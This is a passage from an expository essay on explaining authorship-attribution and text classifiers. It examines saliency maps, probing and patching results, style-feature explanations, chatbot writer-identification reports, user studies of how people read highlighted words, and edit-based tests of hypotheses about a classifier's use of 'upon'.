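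$$\frac{\partial s_{\text{match}}}{\partial h^p_j} = \sum_{i:\; j \text{ is the best match for } i} \frac{\partial \cos(h^a_i, h^p_j)}{\partial h^p_j}$$

A vector that is not the best match for any other vector gets a gradient of zero. Kulumba and colleagues apply this formula to the first passage, but under their own definition of the score it applies to the second. Every vector in the first passage has a best match, so it normally gets a gradient. Matching therefore leaves fewer tokens out of training than they suggest.

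Neither formula gives token scores, because both concern the final layer, where attention has already mixed information between positions, and not the input. The chain rule gives the gradient for the embedding $x_k$ of an input token as

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_k} = \sum_j \left(\frac{\partial h^a_j}{\partial x_k}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial s}{\partial h^a_j}$$

With averaging, the last factor is the same for every $j$, but the first factor still depends on the input token. If changing "however" alters the final vectors more than changing "the" does, "however" can get a much larger gradient. A saliency map of the averaging model can therefore highlight particular words even though all the final vectors get equal gradients.

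The matching score is the sum of one term per token position, so software could colour each word by its term. The colours could still mislead, because each term uses a vector that also depends on the surrounding words. The term at "however", for example, isn't the contribution of "however" alone.

#### Whether averaging loses word order

Averaging and matching both ignore the order of the final vectors, although Kulumba and colleagues argue that only matching can distinguish two passages with the same function words in a different order. In the example above, swapping the candidate's two vectors leaves its matching score at 2, because each vector in the first passage still has the same best match.

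Both models can still use word order, because the transformer can encode it in the word vectors before they reach the scorer. "Dog bites man" and "man bites dog" contain the same words, so the averages of their input vectors would be identical. In a transformer, the final vector for "dog" can depend on whether "dog" comes before or after "bites", so the averages of the final vectors can differ.

Kulumba and colleagues also point out that an average can't contain more information about the author than the full set of vectors, but this doesn't show how much information is lost or that the lost part concerns word order. The two-vector example is more useful because it shows that averaging can lose the differences between individual token vectors.

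### Where the authorship signal appears

One explanation for the gap in recall is that matching teaches the transformer more about style. Kulumba and colleagues tested this with linear probes for features such as word length, punctuation and the frequency of "we". The probes worked almost equally well in every model, including E5. The table shows the largest share of variation in average word length that the probes could predict ($R^2$), and the layer at which patching found the authorship signal.

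| Scorer | Recall@20 | Probe for word length | Layer of authorship signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.121 | 0.575 | 10 |
| Matching tokens | 0.485 | 0.580 | 16 |
| Matching pairs of neighbouring tokens | 0.497 | 0.579 | 15 |
| E5, no training on authorship | 0.167 | 0.576 | not tested |

Kulumba and colleagues conclude that the models contain the same style information but use it differently. The probe results support this for the features tested. The probes used the average of a layer's vectors as input, so the averaging model had the same information about word length in a form that survives averaging. But most of these features are simple counts, and the models might still differ in what they represent about word order or unusual phrases.

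For the patching experiment, Kulumba and colleagues used 148 sets of three passages: an original, a true match and a false match. They ran the false match through the model, but at one layer replaced its activations with those of the true match. They checked how often the model ranked the true match first, where chance is 50%. The table gives the first layer at which the model did so more than 75% of the time.

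The results fit the prediction that averaging makes the transformer gather evidence about the author in earlier layers, so that the evidence survives the average, while matching lets it do so in later layers. During training, the averaging model's signal moved from the upper layers down to the middle. The matching model briefly relied on layers 5 to 10, perhaps because it was matching identical words, before it shifted to the upper layers.

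The exact layers are less certain than they appear in the table. If a patch replaced the activations at every position, later layers would receive information only from the true match, so patching any layer should recover almost the full score. The reported rise from layer to layer makes sense only if the patch replaced activations at some positions and not others, but the definition of the patch doesn't specify which ones.

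The comparison has another weakness. The probe and patching experiments use a variant of the averaging model that combines vectors from all the layers before averaging over tokens. Its scorer can therefore use the middle layers directly, while the matching scorers use only the last layer. This difference might explain part of the gap between layer 10 and layers 15 and 16.

The sample was also small. Kulumba and colleagues patched only the sets that a model had already ranked correctly, which left 28 to 33 sets in the hardest group, where the false match shared at least one author with the original. They acknowledge that 148 sets are too few to distinguish layer 15 from layer 16, and that the layers could differ in another transformer.

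### Explaining authorship by features of style

A literary scholar or a court needs an explanation based on writing habits. *Explainable Authorship Identification in Cultural Heritage Applications* (Setzu, Corbara and colleagues, 2023) calls saliency maps "incomplete explanations" because users still have to work out why the system reached its decision. The paper adds that an attribution usually depends on many tiny clues, such as three-letter sequences, that individually mean little to a reader.

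In an earlier study of the *Epistle to Cangrande*, a Latin letter traditionally attributed to Dante, researchers classified each of the letter's 90 paragraphs separately and coloured it by its score. The colours show which paragraphs look most or least like Dante's work, but not which habits make them look that way. Classifying paragraphs separately also misses any evidence that depends on two paragraphs together.

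*IXAM* (Alshomary, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that explains an attribution by style features instead of individual tokens. The tool shows a two-dimensional map on which authors appear close together if the attribution model represents their writing as similar. When the user zooms in on part of the map, the tool lists features that the authors in that part share. GPT-4o writes one list from samples of their texts, and a program called Gram2Vec makes another by counting grammatical patterns. The tool can then highlight examples of each feature in the disputed text.

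In one example, the attribution model matched a set of anonymous Reddit posts to one of three candidates. The tool listed exclamations, expressions of uncertainty and direct address to the reader as style features that the anonymous posts shared with that candidate's posts. These are much easier to understand than a score for each comma. However, the anonymous posts and several of the matching candidate's posts are about Python and Android phones, while the other two candidates mostly write about other things. The attribution model was trained to favour style over topic, but the list of features can't rule out that topic contributed to the match.

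The explanation uses the attribution model only to find which authors are close together. GPT-4o reads those authors' texts but has no access to the model's internals. If two models group the same authors based on different features, the tool could give the same explanation for both. Three test users found the explanations helpful, but Alshomary and colleagues acknowledge that the explanations may not be faithful. They suggest editing the features in the text and running the model again. For the Reddit posts, a user could replace the exclamation marks with full stops and check whether the match gets weaker.

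### Chatbots that name the writer

In April 2026, several writers reported that Claude Opus 4.7, a chatbot model from Anthropic, could identify them from unpublished writing. Piper wrote in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again* that it named her from drafts, something she wrote in high school, and writing in genres in which she had never published. She had given earlier models the same kind of test, and according to FlowingData's *writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026), Opus 4.7 was the first to get every answer right.

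The columnist Megan McArdle tested shorter and shorter passages to find out how much text the model needed to identify the author. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI end anonymity?* (2026) quotes her results. The model needed 1,441 words of one unpublished text and 1,132 words from the opening of a science fiction novel, but only 124 words of a eulogy for her mother.

Exact recall is the simplest explanation for Llama-3's success with Dickens, but it can't explain these results if the texts were really absent from the training data. The model could still have identified an author from the content. McArdle removed some biographical details from the eulogy because they were too specific, but others may have remained, and a writer's opinions and interests can be as distinctive as her style.

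Stevens (2026) argued in *Claude knows who you are* that his style was enough for the model to identify him. He cleared his custom instructions, hid his name and used a private chat, and the model still identified him from newly written text. The text was about a hobby he had hardly mentioned online, and the instructions around it were not enough alone to produce his name.

Other users who repeated the experiment were less convinced. One had four successes and four failures, and thought the successes came from content. Another found that the model put his name first for several of his articles, but its other guesses were always people from the same online community, often with very different styles. This suggests that the subject or ideas narrowed the guesses to that community, though the model might still have used style to choose between the people in it.

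More reports followed, including one about a later model, Claude Fable, listed in the *‘truesight (stylometry)’ directory* on the writer Gwern's website. But people are more likely to publish a surprising success than a failure, so these reports can't show how often the models are right. The reports also rarely include texts by similar writers, which would show how often a model names the wrong person.

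A better test would vary style and content separately. Researchers could ask many authors for unpublished texts on both familiar and unfamiliar subjects, and have someone else rewrite each text in different words. If a model still names the original author after the rewrite, it must be using the content. If it identifies authors on unfamiliar subjects but fails on the rewritten versions, it is more likely using style. Including false matches from the same field, as Kulumba and colleagues did, would also help show whether a model is identifying Piper's style or naming her for every essay by someone with her interests.

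## What readers infer from highlighted tokens, and how to test it

Few people who see a highlighted text also see rewritten versions to compare it with. They might see that an authorship classifier chose Hamilton and that "upon" has the darkest colour. One reader may conclude that the classifier recognised an old-fashioned style, and another that it counted prepositions. Either could be right, but the map shows only a number for each word, so readers supply their own explanation of how the classifier used those words.

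Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) argue in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* that people understand a model by analogy with their own minds and fill gaps with whatever seems plausible to them. Their experiments tested the more basic question of whether people perceive saliency scores correctly.

### How people read the colours

In the first experiment, 50 online workers each saw 150 short English sentences from reviews. The researchers told them that a model was judging the sentiment of each sentence and that a darker red meant a more important word. For one word in each sentence, the workers rated from 1 to 7 how important it was to the model. The colours were random, so any effect of a word's length or meaning on the ratings would have come from how the workers interpreted the sentence.

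Colour had by far the largest effect on the ratings, but other factors also affected them. Ratings rose with word length, up to about eight letters, and were lower for words in longer sentences. Words with strong sentiment, such as "horrible", got higher ratings than neutral words of the same colour, probably because people confused what influenced the model with what would influence them. People also gave the same colour higher ratings near the end of the 150 sentences than at the beginning.

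Word length also mattered in a second study, in which 25 people rated German sentences for a fact-checking task, and in a third, in which 60 people saw integrated gradients scores from a real sentiment model. The effect of sentiment is less certain because it did not reappear in the third study. A word's position in the sentence affected ratings only in the German study.

One of the workers who left comments gave the word "it" in "took care of it" the top rating of 7, reasoning that the AI must be judging "it" by itself because the spaces between the words had no colour. The worker was inferring the model's internal steps from how the software prints spaces, and the colours had not been produced by a model.

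Schuff and colleagues tried two other displays in the third study:

- **Bar charts.** Each word gets a bar in a separate area, so a long word doesn't get more colour than a short one. This removed the effect of word length.
- **Corrected colours.** A statistical model of the earlier ratings predicts which words people will overrate or underrate, and the software lightens or darkens them to compensate. This removed the drift over the session, but it replaced the word-length effect with a different one that was just as distorting.

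Most of the other effects remained with both displays. The studies show that two words with the same score can leave readers with different impressions, but they can't show how wrong any single rating was, because no shade of red has a correct rating.

The colours of neighbouring words also affect how important a word seems. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar study with 100 people and sentences from Wikipedia. When the colours were random, a dark word on the left made the next word seem more important if the two formed a phrase, as in "New York". A dark neighbour outside the phrase made a word seem less important. With SHAP scores from a real model, the effect within phrases came from the word on the right instead, so its exact form is uncertain. In both cases, readers combined words according to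 the phrases they knew. The model might combine the words differently, and a map with one score per word doesn't show how it combines them.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

Many user studies ask people what they think of an explanation. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) showed 166 people two kinds of explanation for a classifier that detects fake reviews. One highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation. The other was a short text written by a language model, based on cues that people had mentioned in interviews, such as personal detail and a coherent story. People found the written explanations more understandable, satisfying and persuasive.

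That is useful to know when designing a website, but an explanation made from readers' own cues may seem clear to them even if the classifier uses something else. Expert opinions have the same limit. In *Reducing Labeling Effort in Architecture Technical Debt Detection through Active Learning* (2026), ten experts judged explanations of a classifier that looks for signs of poor software design. On average, they rated LIME 4.10 for "causality" and SHAP 3.10. These averages measure how causal the explanations seemed to the experts, since nobody changed words to test whether they affected the classifier's output.

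A stricter test checks whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes such a test for question-answering models. A predictor sees a question, the model's answer and a changed version of the question, and guesses the model's new answer. The predictor then guesses again after seeing an explanation of the first answer. If the second guesses are more accurate, the explanation contained useful information about the model's behaviour.

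*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reports a related experiment in which people edited texts to make a classifier less confident. People who had seen a simple additive classifier's word weights in the training phase lowered its confidence by 3.0 points more than people who had seen no explanation. With BERT as the classifier, neither LIME nor integrated gradients helped people change more predictions in the test phase. Weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help people lower BERT's confidence, especially together with a list of words that mattered across the whole dataset.

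A likely reason is that these weights apply to every text, while a saliency map covers only one.

Author attribution is harder for readers because they can't easily check an explanation against their own judgement. In *Who's the Author?* (Bao, Baumler and colleagues, 2025), 95 people were asked to decide which of two candidates had written a short post. Each person did this ten times, first alone and then with an AI's answer, which was wrong half the time. Some saw only the answer. Others also saw a description of stylistic similarities and differences, versions of the post rewritten in each candidate's style, or both.

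No type of explanation raised overall accuracy, but confidence rose in every group. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell in every group, most clearly among people who saw both explanations. People who saw both were also the least likely to stick with a correct answer against the AI's advice, scoring 0.322 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.467 for people who saw only the AI's answer and 0.542 for people who saw only the rewrites.

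A language model wrote these explanations, and none were saliency maps. Heatmaps appeared only in a list of further help that participants could say they wanted. So the study can't show whether highlighted words would mislead people in the same way, though it does show that people can become more confident about an author without getting better at identifying one.

Descriptions of style have done better in another study. In *Latent Space Interpretation for Stylistic Analysis and Explainable Authorship Attribution* (2024), people chose among three candidates, and agreement among participants rose from 0.03 without explanations to 0.45 with them. The paper concludes that the explanations helped with the task but sometimes had no effect or misled people. Agreement alone is also weak evidence of success, because people can agree on the wrong author.

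### Highlights as a source of hypotheses

Given these limits, a saliency map is better used to start an investigation than to finish one. The Learning Interpretability Tool's tutorial recommends using maps as an "entry point for developing hypotheses", which the user then tests by editing the text.

The tutorial replaces "actress" and "her" with "actor" and "his" in the negative review where integrated gradients and LIME disagreed about those words. The label stayed the same and the classifier was about as confident as before, so it hardly used the difference between the two pairs of words in that sentence, regardless of their saliency scores. But because the edit changed both words at once, it would miss two effects that cancelled out. One sentence also can't show how the classifier treats women in other reviews.

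A second example in the tutorial shows how easily readers can read an explanation into a score. In "a sometimes tedious film", LIME gave "sometimes" a positive score. When the user replaced it with "often", the new word got a negative score of about the same size. The tutorial explains that "often" strengthens the word after it. That is true in English, but a classifier that gave "sometimes" a positive weight and "often" a negative one, whatever word came next, would produce the same two scores.

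The next edit, which replaced "tedious" with "exciting", is more informative. It changed the LIME score for "sometimes" from positive to negative, and its integrated gradients score from strongly to weakly positive. A fixed weight for "sometimes" would not change like this, so the additive explanation becomes less likely. The class scores for the four combinations of "sometimes" or "often" with "tedious" or "exciting" would be even better evidence, because the four-score test for interaction needs only those scores.

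Reading saliency maps one at a time is a slow way to find hypotheses, and a pattern in one text may be a coincidence. In *Understanding Text Classification Data and Models Using Aggregated Input Salience*, Ebert, Jakobovits and Filippova (2023) therefore used a standard clustering program to group similar maps from thousands of texts. They first turned each map into a list with one place for every token in the vocabulary, filled in the gradient norms of the five highest-scoring tokens, and set the rest to zero.

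In a test on 2,500 film reviews that a BERT classifier had labelled negative, four of the five clusters had top words such as "terrible" and "boring". The top tokens of the fifth were "10", "4", "3", "/" and "2". In that cluster, 98% of the reviews contained a rating such as "4/10", which gives away the label, so the classifier could succeed without using the rest of the text. The cluster contained only half of the sampled reviews with such ratings. At least 12% of the reviews in the whole dataset have one.

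In a dataset of Wikipedia comments, another group of similar maps came from comments that begin "redirect talk:". Software had generated these comments, and they made up almost 1% of the training data. A classifier can learn very little from them about the difference between toxic and harmless language.

Ebert and colleagues also tested whether the toxic-comment classifier used the words highlighted in its saliency maps. They took the ten words with the highest average saliency scores in toxic comments and inserted each one into 10,000 harmless comments. This raised the probability of "toxic" by an average of 0.41, compared with 0.31 for words chosen because they often occur in toxic comments. Masking the ten words in toxic comments lowered the probability by 0.34, compared with 0.22 for the frequent words. The classifier therefore used the highlighted words, and the maps were better than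 word frequency alone for finding words it used.

But the lists don't show where each token appeared in the text, and Ebert and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't find patterns that depend on word order.

### Four hypotheses about "upon"

Suppose an author classifier attributes this sentence to Hamilton, and its saliency map highlights "upon":

"Upon the king's death, the council relied on an old custom."

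At least four rules would explain the highlight. Each of them adds points to the class score for Hamilton:

- **Presence.** The classifier adds 2 points if "upon" is anywhere in the text.
- **Count.** It adds 2 points for every "upon", much as Mosteller and Wallace's sum did.
- **Position.** It adds 2 points if "upon" is the first word of a sentence.
- **Next word.** It adds 2 points if the text has an "upon" without "a" or "an" after it.

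If the user removes words by replacing them with blanks, occlusion and Shapley values produce the same map under all four rules, with "upon" scoring 2 and every other word 0.

Five edits can tell the rules apart. The table gives the change in the class score that each rule predicts:

| Edit | Presence | Count | Position | Next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace "Upon" with "On" | −2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
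| Change "relied on" to "relied upon" | 0 | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Keep "relied upon" and replace "Upon" with "On" | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 |
| Move "upon the king's death" to the end | 0 | 0 | −2 | 0 |
| Change "the king's" to "a king's" | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

In the third row, the change is from the sentence that already has "relied upon".

The first edit shows whether the classifier uses "upon" when "on" is the alternative, but not which rule it follows. Each of the other edits tests one rule. Only the count rule predicts a rise from adding a second "upon", and only the presence rule predicts no change from removing the first "upon" but keeping the second. Moving the phrase makes a difference only under the position rule, and using "a king's" makes a difference only under the next-word rule.

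A real classifier will give less tidy results, because every edit changes something else as well. The word "a" might be slight evidence for Madison by itself. The user can check this by making the same change in a sentence that begins with "On". If the class score falls by 2.3 after "Upon" and by 0.3 after "On", then

$$[F(\text{Upon the}) - F(\text{Upon a})] - [F(\text{On the}) - F(\text{On a})] = 2.3 - 0.3 = 2.0$$

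The difference of 2.0 is the interaction between "upon" and the next word, and the calculation is the four-score test again.

Moving the phrase also changes "Upon" to "upon", which many tokenizers treat as a different token. A user who sees the score fall can test for this by lowercasing the "U" in the original sentence. If the score falls just as far, the capital letter mattered and the position may not have.

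The true rule may also combine several on the list, or not be on the list. If moving the phrase lowers the score by 0.8 points and substituting "a king's" lowers it by 1.2, both position and the next word matter. The user should also repeat the edits in many sentences, as Ebert and colleagues did with their insertions, because "relied upon" could be a favourite phrase of Hamilton's, in which case "rested upon" might have no effect.

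With enough sentences, edits like these can show whether the classifier uses "upon" and how the word's effect depends on other words and on word order, but not the steps inside the network. If the results fit the next-word rule, the network might add 2 points only when it detects an "upon" without "a" or "an" after it, or it might add 2 points for every "upon" and subtract them when "a" or "an" follows. As with networks A and B, researchers would need patching to find out which.
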